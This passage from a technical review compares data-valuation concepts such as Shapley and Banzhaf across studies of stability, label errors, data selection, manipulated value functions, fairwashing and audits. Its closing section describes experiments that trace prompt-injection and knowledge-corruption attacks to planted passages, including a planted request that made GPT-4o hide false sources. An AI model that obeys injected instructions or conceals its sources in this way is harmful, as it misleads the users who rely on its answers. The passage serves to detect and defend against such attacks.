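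Wang and Jia also varied the noise by averaging each measurement over more or fewer training runs. Banzhaf rankings were again the most stable, ahead of the other semivalues and the least core. But the estimates for each concept used only 2,000 coalitions, which gives permutation sampling just ten arrival orders on a dataset of 200 examples and four on a dataset of 500.

Their cleanest comparison used ten artificial data points, few enough to calculate every score exactly, so estimation error could not affect the rankings. They added normally distributed noise to the accuracy of an ordinary logistic regression, and Banzhaf again gave the most stable ranking. However, the noise was equally strong for every coalition, which is the case where theory already favors Banzhaf. The test therefore confirms the mathematics but does not show that real training noise behaves this way.

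### Reweighting examples and finding wrong labels

A stable ranking is useful only if it also puts the right examples at the top or bottom. Wang and Jia tested this on 13 datasets with neural networks. In the first task, they rescaled the scores to range from 0 to 1, weighted the training examples by these scores, and measured the resulting model's accuracy. In the second, they flipped 10 percent of the labels and flagged the 10 percent of examples with the lowest scores. Since they flagged about as many examples as they had flipped, the F1-score they report is roughly the share of wrong labels found. Random guessing would find 10 percent.

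| | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, Shapley | Accuracy, Banzhaf | Wrong labels, Shapley | Wrong labels, Banzhaf | Wrong labels, best other concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.745 | 0.135 | 0.193 | 0.165, leave-one-out |
| FMNIST | 0.586 | 0.581 | 0.591 | 0.135 | 0.156 | 0.164, leave-one-out |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.642 | 0.152 | 0.220 | 0.086, leave-one-out |
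| Click | 0.570 | 0.589 | 0.600 | 0.116 | 0.206 | 0.096, leave-one-out |
| Fraud | 0.906 | 0.899 | 0.923 | 0.650 | 0.470 | 0.590, Beta(4, 1) |
| Creditcard | 0.632 | 0.654 | 0.660 | 0.260 | 0.270 | 0.280, Beta(4, 1) |
| Vehicle | 0.791 | 0.808 | 0.814 | 0.410 | 0.450 | 0.430, Beta(16, 1) |
| Apsfail | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.925 | 0.470 | 0.490 | 0.420, Beta(4, 1) |
| Phoneme | 0.758 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.236, Beta(4, 1) |
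| Wind | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.832 | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.520, Beta(4, 1) |
| Pol | 0.841 | 0.836 | 0.856 | 0.440 | 0.470 | 0.400, Beta(4, 1) |
| CPU | 0.895 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.460 | 0.350 | 0.480, Beta(4, 1) |
| 2DPlanes | 0.829 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.512 | 0.422 | 0.471, Beta(4, 1) |

Reweighting the data by Banzhaf value gave the highest accuracy on ten datasets and tied with Shapley on 2DPlanes, while versions of Beta Shapley won narrowly on Apsfail and CPU. On average, Banzhaf weights raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points over equal weights and 0.8 points over Shapley weights. Shapley weights were slightly less accurate than equal weights on four datasets.

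The results for detecting wrong labels are mixed. Wang and Jia describe Banzhaf as the best overall, and it came first on six datasets, compared with three each for Shapley and Beta(4, 1) and one for leave-one-out. But Shapley found more of the wrong labels on average, 34.8 percent against Banzhaf's 32.9 percent, because its wins were by wide margins. On Fraud, for example, Shapley found 65 percent and Banzhaf 47 percent, with standard errors of about 3 and 2 points.

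The number of training examples may explain part of the pattern. Each estimate used 100,000 measurements, enough for 50 arrival orders with 2,000 examples or 500 orders with 200 examples. Banzhaf beat Shapley on all four of the larger datasets. On the nine smaller ones, which allowed more arrival orders, each won four times and they tied once, but Shapley's average was higher, at 44 percent against 39 percent.

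### Weights that suit one task and not another

Li and Yu ran similar tests with 21 weighted Banzhaf values, from p = 0 to p = 1 in steps of 0.05. They report results for 20 datasets, most with 1,000 training examples, and trained each model in a single pass through the data. They used ten random seeds and 400,000 measurements for each estimate, and flipped 20 percent of the labels. They measured stability by averaging the rank correlation over all 45 pairs of seeds.

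The raw Banzhaf value (p = 0.5) gave the most stable ranking on only one of the 20 datasets, Letter. A lower p was best on 16 datasets and a higher p on three. The best p for finding wrong labels was usually lower still, at 0.05 on 13 datasets. No dataset had the same best p for both tasks. The table shows six of the datasets, and its last three columns give the share of wrong labels found.

| | Most stable p | Best p for wrong labels | Stability, Banzhaf | Stability, Shapley | Found, Banzhaf | Found, Shapley | Found, best p |
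|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2DPlanes | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.839 | 0.256 | 0.346 | 0.412 | 0.609 |
| Phoneme | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.588 | 0.325 | 0.382 | 0.376 | 0.492 |
| Covertype | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.832 | 0.234 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.518 |
| Letter | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.966 | 0.197 | 0.467 | 0.336 | 0.552 |
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.581 | 0.011 | 0.625 | 0.229 | 0.625 |
| Pendigits | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.806 | 0.113 | 0.814 | 0.390 | 0.822 |

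The Banzhaf ranking was far more stable than the Shapley ranking on both 2DPlanes and Covertype, but it found fewer wrong labels on 2DPlanes and exactly the same share on Covertype. A low p probably helps find wrong labels because a coalition at p = 0.05 has about 50 of the 1,000 examples, so one wrong label can noticeably change the model. At p = 0.5, a coalition has about 500 examples, so one wrong label has less effect.

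The results for the best p are somewhat too favorable, because Li and Yu chose it from 21 candidates after seeing which labels each had found. Someone looking for unknown errors cannot do this. But p = 0.05 was best so often that it would have been a reasonable choice in advance for datasets like these.

The ranking of raw Banzhaf and Shapley also differed between the two studies. Banzhaf detected more wrong labels than Shapley on 18 of Li and Yu's 20 datasets, including Wind, where it led by 62 percent to 36. In Wang and Jia's test on Wind, Shapley had led by 57 percent to 36. The studies used different models, numbers of examples and shares of flipped labels, and any of these could explain the reversal. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the concept that works better on a dataset will still do so with a different model.

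### A replication without training noise

Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, repeated a study of class-wise Shapley, a variant for classifiers, and added Banzhaf and the least core. Class-wise Shapley changes v so that accuracy on an example's own class counts for more than accuracy on other classes. The idea is that a mislabeled example can raise a model's overall accuracy while making it worse at recognizing the example's true class.

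Their main tests used logistic regression on nine datasets, with 500 training examples in all but one. Training on the same examples always gave the same model, so only the choice of coalitions could make the rankings differ. Unlike in the earlier studies, Shapley had the largest budget, with roughly 125,000 measurements compared with 5,000 each for Banzhaf and the least core.

Semmler and de Benito Delgado deleted the highest-scoring examples first and measured how quickly accuracy fell. Despite the smaller budget, Banzhaf found influential examples better than class-wise Shapley on eight of the nine datasets. The exception was Covertype, whose seven classes range from 0.5 to 49 percent of the data. The least core often failed, but it matched Banzhaf on Phoneme. The researchers had wanted to use more coalitions for the least core, but the software that solves its linear program often failed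 to finish.

Banzhaf did poorly at finding wrong labels. The ordinary Shapley value matched or beat the class-wise version on most datasets, and both beat Banzhaf. Semmler and de Benito Delgado guess that one wrong label has little effect in most of the coalitions that Banzhaf counts. The small budget may also have contributed. They tried Banzhaf with permutation sampling, using much more computation, and it did no better. This doesn't settle whether the budget mattered, because permutation sampling produces coalitions of every size, and Banzhaf gives almost no weight to most of those sizes.

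The replication also separates instability caused by training noise from instability caused by sampling coalitions, which the earlier experiments mixed. Even without training noise, no example stayed among the highest Shapley scores in all 20 runs, and the same was true of Beta Shapley. A budget 25 times as large as Banzhaf's was still too small for permutation sampling to produce a reliable Shapley ranking. Leave-one-out, which came last in Wang and Jia's test, was almost perfectly stable in the replication because it needs no random coalitions, the model was deterministic and the dataset was fixed.

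A stable ranking isn't necessarily a good one, because sorting the examples by file name would also give the same ranking every time. Semmler and de Benito Delgado call stability necessary but not sufficient for good results.

They also tested whether scores from a model that needs little compute remain useful for a different model. When they used logistic regression scores to delete the top examples from a neural network's training data, Banzhaf did better than the other methods on eight of nine datasets. When the second model was an ensemble of decision trees, they judged every method ineffective on five of the nine. An auditor who calculates scores on a small substitute model should therefore check some of them by deleting examples from the training data of the model under investigation.

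### Whether high scorers make a good training set

Data selection is a harder test than finding errors, because the chosen examples have to work well together. In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on the highest-scoring examples with models trained on random subsets of the same size. The standard tests used 200 examples and logistic regression, with Shapley values estimated from 500 arrival orders. Larger tests adapted the language models BERT and Llama-2-7B, both old and small by current standards, using between 2,490 and 25,000 texts. These larger tests approximated the effect of retraining instead of training a new model for each coalition.

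On ordinary datasets without added errors, selecting data by Shapley, Banzhaf or Beta Shapley scores was unreliable and sometimes did worse than random choice. These failures are more serious because Tian and colleagues measured success on the same validation examples they had used to compute the scores, which should have given the scored subsets an advantage over random ones.

Redundancy alone can cause such a failure. Suppose a test has eight questions. Training examples X1 and X2 are copies, and either one teaches a model to answer six of the questions. Example Y teaches it to answer the other two. Under both Shapley and Banzhaf, each copy scores 3 and Y scores 2, so choosing the two highest-scoring examples selects both copies and yields six correct answers. A random pair averages 22/3 ≈ 7.3, because two of the three possible pairs include Y and yield all eight. Leave-one-out scores each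 copy 0 and Y 2, so it happens to select a best pair.

The scores in this example are noise-free and correct as averages of marginal contributions. The mistake is adding them up as if a training example's value did not depend on which others are already in the set. Tian and colleagues also found two real training examples that had the same Shapley value, 0.0036, but helped with largely different questions. The correlation between the two examples' scores on individual validation questions was only 0.18.

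Their remedy, called NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value for each validation question. This needs no further training runs, because the measurements that give a model's overall accuracy also show which questions it got right. NASH then builds the training set one example at a time, and at each step makes the following sum as large as possible:

Σ_q −exp(−λ × total score of the chosen examples on question q)

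Extra credit on a question whose total is already high adds little to this sum, so the method tends to select examples that help with other questions. From X1, X2 and Y, it first selects one of the copies, then Y if λ is above about 1.4 or the second copy if λ is lower. In the experiments, NASH usually outperformed ordinary Shapley selection over a wide range of λ, and it also improved selection by Banzhaf and Beta Shapley.

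Shapley selection worked better when the data varied more in quality. Its advantage over random choice grew as Tian and colleagues raised the share of flipped labels from 0 to 30 percent. It also did fairly well on two of their three main language tasks, where some of the data were uneven in quality to begin with. Wrong labels do harm in most training sets, but a useful example can be worthless in a set that already contains similar ones. Success at finding wrong labels is therefore weak evidence that a concept can choose a good training set.

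### Errors that repeat in every run

A stable ranking removes one opportunity for manipulation. If rankings from different seeds are unrelated, as the Shapley rankings nearly were in the CIFAR-10 experiment, anyone who can rerun the calculation can choose the result they prefer. With five unrelated rankings, a given example has a 97 percent chance of reaching the top half at least once. If the ranking barely changes with the seed, there is much less to choose from, and an outside auditor can check the reported result by repeating the calculation.

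Repeating the training runs does not reveal a distortion that is the same in every run. Suppose someone adds one percentage point to the measured accuracy of every coalition that contains a favored example. Every semivalue then raises that example's score by exactly one point, regardless of the seed. With 50,000 measurements, training noise with a standard deviation of one point changes a Banzhaf score by about 0.009 points. The deliberate error would be more than 100 times as large as the random one, and the five rankings would still agree closely.

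An auditor can find failures that repeated runs miss by secretly flipping some labels, or adding a few examples with a known effect, and checking where they rank. The experiments with wrong labels do this, but they flip labels at random. Someone who wants to hide harmful data can choose which examples to alter and duplicate them, so a method that finds random errors may miss deliberate ones.

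## Studies of manipulated value functions and reports

The valuator defines the value function v and computes the scores, so it can introduce a bias that repeats in every run. Diehl and Wilson measured how much a valuator can change the scores using only value functions that look reasonable. Other researchers have studied people who leave v unchanged but falsify the numbers that go into it, such as contributors who train on the wrong data.

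### Choices that a valuator can defend

Diehl and Wilson examine three choices that leave the finished model unchanged but affect the scores. They use the term "ambiguity set" for the value functions that a valuator could defend.

One choice is how to treat very small coalitions, for example by giving every coalition below a minimum size the value of an untrained model. The open-source package OpenDataVal ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the dataset or learning algorithm, so a user who overlooks the setting makes this choice unknowingly.

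A valuator can also rescale the performance score, which can change marginal contributions because they depend on the size of score differences. For example, mean squared error and its square root always rank two price-prediction models the same way, but they measure the gap between them differently.

The third choice is how to weigh different errors. A medical test can miss an ill patient or raise a false alarm about a healthy one, and people rarely agree on how bad one error is compared with the other. One common score, net benefit, is correct detections minus w times the false alarms, where w is a weight.

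Diehl and Wilson measure who benefits by a group's total score, a single example's rank, or the share of a group that remains after deleting the lowest-scoring data. They prove that a valuator can often find the function that gives a chosen group the highest total with little more computation than honest scoring needs. Many of the candidate functions use the same trained models, so the valuator only has to combine existing measurements differently.

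### Which concepts each choice affects

The effect of a minimum coalition size depends on how much weight a concept puts on small coalitions. With 1,000 training examples, changing v for all coalitions of fewer than 100 examples affects an example's marginal contributions to coalitions of 0 to 99 others. The table gives the share of each concept's weight that falls on coalitions of these sizes.

| | 1,000 examples, minimum 100 | 1,000 examples, minimum 5 | 20 examples, minimum 5 |
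|---|---|---|---|
| Beta Shapley, Beta(4, 1) | 34% | 2% | 65% |
| Shapley value | 10% | 0.5% | 25% |
| Raw Banzhaf value | less than 10^−160 | less than 10^−280 | 1% |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These shares can understate the effect on the scores, because the first few examples often improve a model most. If the minimum is 100, the first 99 examples in each random order receive no credit, and the hundredth receives credit for the combined effect of the first 100.

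Rescaling the score can change both the Shapley and the Banzhaf ranking. Suppose a model can learn from three examples, E, F and G, with these errors:

| Trained on | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| E | 100 | 10 |
| F | 81 | 9 |
| E and G | 4 | 2 |
| F and G | 16 | 4 |

In this example, the value function v is the negative of the error, and there are three players, E, F and G. Under both Shapley and Banzhaf, E's attribution minus F's is the average of v({E}) − v({F}) and v({E, G}) − v({F, G}). With squared errors, this average is (−19 + 12)/2 = −3.5, so F ranks higher, but with their square roots it is (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5, so E ranks higher.

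Leave-one-out ranks E above F either way, because deleting E leaves a pair with a larger error than deleting F does. Each leave-one-out score is v(N) minus the value of the model that remains after the deletion, so a worse remaining model means a higher score. Rescaling therefore doesn't change the ranking if it preserves the order of the models.

Changing the performance metric can change the ranking under every concept. Suppose a hospital has a basic diagnostic model and can add data from provider X, provider Y or both. It tests each version on 100 patients, 10 of whom are ill.

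| Added data | Ill patients found | False alarms | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 86 |
| X | 8 | 15 | 83 |
| Y | 4 | 2 | 92 |
| X and Y | 8 | 9 | 89 |

Each provider makes the same difference whether or not the other takes part, so all semivalues and the least core give the same scores. If v counts correct answers, X scores −3 and Y scores 6. If v counts the ill patients found, X scores 4 and Y scores 0. If v is net benefit, X scores 4 − 7w and Y scores 6w, so X ranks above Y when w is below 4/13 (about 0.31). Whether X's data are valuable depends on how much harm a false alarm does, so choosing another cooperative-game concept cannot settle it.

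### How far the scores moved on real data

Diehl and Wilson tested these choices on five datasets, using simple models and changing one choice at a time. They set minimum coalition sizes of up to 10 percent of the dataset, switched between squared errors and their square roots, and varied w from 1 to 1.5. They scaled the Shapley values so that the average payment was one unit.

On a credit dataset, the choice of minimum size changed the median example's payment by about 5 times the average payment, and some payments by up to 15 times. Measuring in average payments can make the changes look large, because if the full model is only slightly better than an untrained one, the average is small compared with many individual gains and losses. Each change is also the difference between the functions that pay an example most and least, and no single function pays every example the most. However, payments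 to random groups containing a tenth of the data also changed, so a valuator could favor a whole group.

The rankings followed the pattern of the size weights. Changing the minimum size moved many examples far in the Shapley ranking but hardly affected the Banzhaf ranking. The two rankings were about equally unstable under the other two choices. A filter that removes the lowest tenth would remove between 2 and 5 percent of examples under some value functions but keep them under others.

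Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) compared more performance metrics in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*. They scored 100 training examples from each of eight datasets, using the same arrival orders for every metric. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of examples that two metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The F1-score combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. Log-loss penalizes a model for assigning a low probability to the right answer, and the comparison uses its negative so that higher is better.

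| | Accuracy and F1, Shapley | Accuracy and F1, Beta(4, 1) | Accuracy and F1, Banzhaf | Accuracy and log-loss, Shapley | Accuracy and log-loss, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | −0.44 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
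| CPU | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

On the Credit dataset, switching from accuracy to F1 reverses about 74 percent of pairs in the Shapley ranking. The Banzhaf ranking is more stable on every dataset except Pol. But Banzhaf has no advantage when the alternative is log-loss, where the average correlation is close to zero for both concepts.

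The disagreement between accuracy and F1 is surprising because Tamine and colleagues tried to make every model label the same share of cases positive. If they had succeeded on the test cases, each metric would rise by a fixed amount with every additional correct detection. Because semivalues are linear, each one would then rank the examples identically under both metrics. The share must therefore have varied between coalitions, probably most between small ones. That would also explain why Shapley and Beta Shapley were more sensitive than Banzhaf.

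The Banzhaf results also need some caution. To save computation, the researchers stopped processing an arrival order once ten arrivals had barely changed the metric. This may have cut off many orders before they reached coalitions of about 50 members, which largely determine the Banzhaf values.

Changing the learning algorithm had a smaller effect. On four datasets, the Shapley rankings from logistic regression and a small neural network had Spearman correlations of 0.62 to 0.82, compared with 0.67 to 0.93 for Banzhaf.

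### The spatial signature

Tamine and colleagues also visualize the effect of changing the metric by plotting each training example as a point whose coordinates are its scores under two basic value functions. They call the result the dataset's spatial signature. For a binary classifier, one function measures correct positive predictions and the other measures all positive predictions.

In the hospital example, X adds 4 correct detections and 11 positive predictions in total, so it lies at (4, 11). Y adds no detections and removes 6 positive predictions, so it lies at (0, −6). The contribution to accuracy is twice the first coordinate minus the second, which gives 8 − 11 = −3 for X and 0 + 6 = 6 for Y.

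Any metric that is a weighted sum of the two coordinates corresponds to a direction on this map, and the examples rank by how far they lie in that direction. Changing the metric rotates the direction, and two examples swap ranks when the direction passes perpendicular to the line between them. If all the points lie on one line through the origin, the ranking stays the same until the direction passes perpendicular to that line, and then reverses completely. Metrics such as F1 contain a division, so the map only approximates them.

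The robustness measure R_p is the average angle the direction must turn before p pairs of examples have swapped order, divided by 45 degrees, the largest possible average. With 100 examples there are 4,950 pairs, so p = 500 is about a tenth of them. On Titanic, R_500 is 0.058 for Shapley and 0.44 for Banzhaf, which correspond to average turns of about 3 and 20 degrees.

Banzhaf has the highest R_500 on all eight datasets. Tamine and colleagues find that its points usually lie closer to a single line. On Titanic, the two basic functions agree most about which examples matter in medium-sized coalitions, where Banzhaf puts nearly all its weight. On Breast, they agree at every coalition size, and the concepts differ less. However, Shapley scores higher than Banzhaf on Breast for p = 1,000 and 1,500, and on Credit when the metric can combine accuracy, F1 and recall (the share of positive cases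 found).

R_p is also a poor guide to how much a ranking changes between two particular metrics. On Pol, it is higher for Banzhaf than for Shapley (0.19 against 0.09), even though the Banzhaf ranking changes more between accuracy and F1. The measure averages over all directions, including metrics nobody would defend, such as one that gives credit for any positive prediction, right or wrong. An auditor can learn more that is relevant by comparing the rankings under the metrics in dispute.

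### Contributors who misreport their data

Sometimes the valuator is honest but cannot see the data. In federated learning, several companies train a shared model without showing each other their records, and a coordinator scores their contributions by asking them to retrain on various subsets. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) examines companies that train the original model honestly but use different data during this later valuation.

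Suppose each company's data consist of several blocks, the blocks are the players, and a company's score is the sum of its blocks' scores. This total is a weighted sum of measurements of v. For a company with m blocks, the weight on a coalition of k blocks, of which l belong to the company, is:

l × ω(k − 1) − (m − l) × ω(k)

Here ω(s) is the semivalue's weight on each coalition of s other blocks. The first term is positive because the coalition's performance is credited to the company's l blocks in it. The second is negative because the same performance is the baseline for the company's missing blocks. If the total weight is negative, the company gains when the coalition's model performs badly, even though the company helps train it.

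Under Banzhaf, this happens when a coalition contains fewer than half of the company's blocks. Under Shapley, it happens when the company's share of the coalition's blocks is smaller than its share of all blocks. Leave-one-out compares the full model with models that each lack one block, so a company with more than one block helps produce every baseline for its own data.

Zheng and colleagues divided three datasets among three companies and let a randomly chosen company misreport in each of 90 runs. The table shows the increase in that company's score.

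| | Different records | Different features | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.99 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value | 0.42 (139%) | 0.08 (106%) | 0.16 (210%) |
| Raw Banzhaf value | 0.16 (348%) | 0.04 (81%) | 0.08 (262%) |
| Beta Shapley, Beta(4, 1) | 0.003 (16%) | 0 | 0 |
| Truth-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The increases for leave-one-out exceed 5,000 percent, mainly because the scores under honest reporting were close to zero. Leave-one-out is also the most exposed to manipulation in absolute terms, although it was the safest concept against changes to small coalitions. Beta(4, 1) does well because its weights fall quickly with coalition size, keeping the negative term small. Its two zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, since the researchers tested only misreports that lower v in those settings.

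Misreporting also led the coordinator to choose worse data. When companies held different records, a model trained on the two blocks with the highest Shapley scores was 89.9 percent accurate after honest valuation and 83.5 percent accurate after misreporting.

### The price of truthful valuation

Zheng and colleagues prove which linear and efficient rules make honesty the best strategy. They are the rules in which a company's total depends only on coalitions where each company contributes all of its data or none, and no coalition that includes the company has a negative weight. The proof assumes that each company believes its full, honest dataset produces the best model it can help to train. Misreporting can then only lower v for coalitions where a higher v would raise the company's total.

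The proposed rule, Truth-Shapley, meets this condition by treating each company as one player and calculating its Shapley value. A second Shapley calculation then divides that value among the company's blocks, scoring each subset of blocks by the Shapley value the company would have earned by contributing only that subset. False reports about partial datasets can change this division but not the company's total.

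Truth-Shapley does not satisfy symmetry or the dummy axiom for blocks that belong to different companies, although both still hold between companies and within each one. In the earlier game where X owns two indispensable records and Y owns one, the three records are interchangeable, but Truth-Shapley gives each of X's records 1/4 and Y's record 1/2.

This also gives companies a reason to open false accounts, since X would receive 2/3 instead of 1/2 by registering its records separately. Adding up the Shapley values of single records removes that incentive, but this sum is the score that companies inflated in the experiment. A platform therefore has to decide whether it is easier to verify who owns each account or what data each company used.

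Truth-Shapley needs less computation than the ordinary Shapley value of the blocks. With three companies and four blocks each, it requires evaluating 176 different coalitions instead of 4,096. Its guarantee does not cover a company that also wants to damage the shared model, because the proof assumes the original training data were honest.

### Explanations shaped by the audited company

The clearest examples of a developer misleading an auditor involve SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values for a model's input features. Auditors use SHAP to check whether a model relies on a protected characteristic such as race. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments by Slack and colleagues on predictions of income and criminal reoffending. Their models discriminated, but SHAP and a similar method, LIME, produced explanations that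 made the models look fair, with little loss of accuracy.

The survey also describes "fairwashing", in which a company explains an unfair model by presenting a second model that makes similar predictions for apparently fair reasons. Aïvodji and colleagues formalized the idea in 2019. Later work proved that fairwashing remains possible even when the original model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on such explanations instead of inspecting the model.

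A company may be able to manipulate SHAP explanations without changing its model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) considers a vendor who prepares the data and an auditor who receives only the prepared version. The way the vendor groups the categories of a feature such as race can change how important that feature appears under SHAP, and the auditor cannot undo the grouping.

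In all these cases, the auditor can apply the Shapley formula correctly and still get a misleading result. Switching to Banzhaf would weight the same answers differently but would not make them more truthful. The studies concern input features, but audits of passages or training data through a company's interface have the same weakness.

### Fixing v and reporting ranges

If the parties fix v before anyone computes a score, a valuator can't search for a favorable function afterward. The agreement has to cover even details that seem routine, such as how to handle missing entries. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards*, tested 12 ways of doing this in nine datasets and found that the choice reordered Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores. Two of the Shapley rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.32, though some of the difference may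 be estimation error. Naggita and LaChance recommend publishing each set of scores with a standard card that lists the scores' intended use and design choices.

Documentation alone does not prevent a party from searching for a favorable rule before the agreement. Diehl and Wilson ran their main experiments on a laptop in less than a day, so a party that already has the data could do the same and propose the rule that suits it best. Diehl and Wilson suggest industry standards or a specification that the affected parties agree on. It is safest to settle the rules before any party can test them on the data.

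When several value functions remain defensible, the valuator can report the range of scores they produce. Like manipulation, this often takes little extra computation, because different metrics can use the same trained models. For net benefit, the two extreme values of w are enough to find the range, because each score changes linearly with w. In the hospital example, with w between 0.2 and 1, X scores between −3 and 2.6 and Y scores between 1.2 and 6.

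The reliability of a range depends on which functions are used to compute it. Someone who wants a clear result can leave out inconvenient functions, and someone suspected of causing harm can add doubtful ones until the range includes zero. The parties should therefore also agree on the list of functions in advance.

### Checking the reported measurements

An outsider can find false scores by recomputing them, but needs access to the real model or data. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reexamined an audit of Amazon's product recommendations by the news organization The Markup, which had built a stand-in for Amazon's private model. SHAP gave contradictory explanations for two random forest stand-ins with different settings. A stand-in can predict accurately for different reasons than the original model, so matching Amazon's outputs does not validate the stand-in's explanation.

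An auditor with partial access can make the company report all its measurements, then check a random sample by recomputing it. Godinot and colleagues use a related idea in fairness audits, planting "canary" queries among the real ones to expose a provider who alters answers. They account for the chance that the provider recognizes a canary and leaves its answer alone. In their earlier example, the provider had to change only two of 400 answers. If 40 of the 400 were canaries, it would alter at least one canary by chance 19 percent of the time, or 10 percent if it could recognize and avoid half of them.

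How well such checks protect an attribution score depends on the concept. Suppose there are ten players, v is always 0 or 1, and the company reports the values of all 1,024 coalitions. One false value can change a leave-one-out score by 1 and a Shapley score by 0.1, but a raw Banzhaf score by only 1/512, so raising a Banzhaf score by 0.1 takes 52 false values. A random check of a tenth of the coalitions would find a single false value only 10 percent of the time, but would find at least one of 52 more than 99 percent of the time.

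An auditor can do better by always checking the coalitions with the largest weights. Eleven measurements are enough to verify every leave-one-out score. For Shapley, the auditor can check the empty and full coalitions and the 20 that contain only one player or lack only one. Raising a score by 0.1 then takes at least nine false answers elsewhere. Checking a random tenth of the remaining coalitions would catch at least one of them about 61 percent of the time.

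Randomness in training makes this harder, because the auditor must tolerate small differences between honest measurements. The Banzhaf value offers no extra protection against a company that shifts every answer in its favor within that tolerance.

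## Experiments that trace attacks to passages in a model's context

An investigator who can run the model doesn't have to trust anyone else's measurements, so the opponent is whoever planted text in the context, for example on a web page that a search tool retrieves. Context traceback is the search for the passages that caused a bad output. The investigator holds that output fixed, and v(S) is again the probability of the output given the instruction and the passages in S.

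### Searching by groups

Long contexts require many model runs. With 200 passages, a single random arrival order takes 200. TracLLM, the method of Wang and colleagues, therefore starts with a few large groups of neighboring passages as the players. It scores the groups, keeps the K best, halves each one, and repeats until K single passages remain. For 200 passages and K = 5, it begins with eight groups of 25 and reaches single passages after five or six rounds. With one arrival order per round, this takes at most 58 runs in total.

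Wang and colleagues prove that this search finds every culprit when the output requires all the culprits together, or when any one of them is enough to produce it. The proof assumes that there are at most K culprits, v is always 0 or 1, and the groups' scores are exact Shapley values.

The guarantee can fail in the height example, which combines the two cases. Suppose A and C fall into one group and B into another. B's group scores zero, because the first group produces the answer without B, and B produces nothing without C. The search may then discard B before separating A from C.

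### When each planted passage is enough

Wang and colleagues planted the attacks themselves, so they knew which passages were responsible. Their main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model by current standards, and they found similar patterns in other models. In the prompt-injection tests, they cut long documents into 100-word passages and, at five random places, inserted an instruction to give a certain wrong answer. In the knowledge-corruption tests, they added five false documents per question to a search database and gave the model the 50 documents each search returned.

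Each method had to select five passages. For one dataset of each kind, the table shows what share of those five were planted and how many seconds the method took per output.

| | Injected instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds | False documents (NQ) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-passage score | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 arrival orders | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
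| Shapley, 20 arrival orders | 0.95 | 1,876 | 0.89 | 304 |
| ContextCite, 500 subsets | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

TracLLM found 89 percent of the false documents, but the single-passage score found 87 percent in about one eightieth of the time. This score is v({i}), the probability of the output when passage i is the whole context. It ranks passages in the same order as the weighted Banzhaf value with p = 0. Most of the planted passages can produce the wrong answer alone, which is why this score does well here and leave-one-out fails.

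The weak Shapley result on MuSiQue comes mostly from the small number of arrival orders. If any one of five copies is enough, only the first to arrive gets credit, so each copy has a one-in-five chance of credit in each order. Over five orders, a copy has a 33 percent chance of never getting credit, so Shapley should find about 67 percent of the copies. It found between 68 and 79 percent on the three injection datasets. With 20 orders, the same calculation gives 99 percent, and Shapley found 93 to 98 percent.

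With 20 orders, the scores found only 76 to 89 percent of the false documents, so something other than sampling must limit them. Perhaps some of the documents were not persuasive enough by themselves. The single-passage score should find nearly every document that is persuasive by itself, but it found only 75 to 87 percent.

ContextCite's linear fit, which estimates Banzhaf values, has a related problem because few subsets show what happens when all five copies are missing. If each passage has a 50 percent chance of being in a subset, all five are absent from only one subset in 32. That is about 16 of the 500 subsets, and would be about two of ContextCite's default 64.

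The single-passage score falls behind TracLLM when the attacker plants fewer instructions or documents. With one injected instruction per document, the score found 84 percent of the planted passages and TracLLM found 93 percent. With one false document per question, the figures were 78 and 92 percent.

Deleting the passages that TracLLM named is a more direct test of whether they caused the output. In tests with three planted instructions, the attacks succeeded 77 to 96 percent of the time before the deletion and at most 3 percent afterward. This shows that deleting the named passages can stop an attack, but not that TracLLM named every passage responsible. In the height example, deleting C alone would also change the answer, yet A and B would remain in the context.

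Asking a model to name its own sources takes far less computation, but an attacker can interfere with the answer. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which documents supported the wrong answer, 88 percent of the documents it named on NQ were false. After they added a request to each false document not to cite it, the share fell to 50 percent.

### Passages that matter only together

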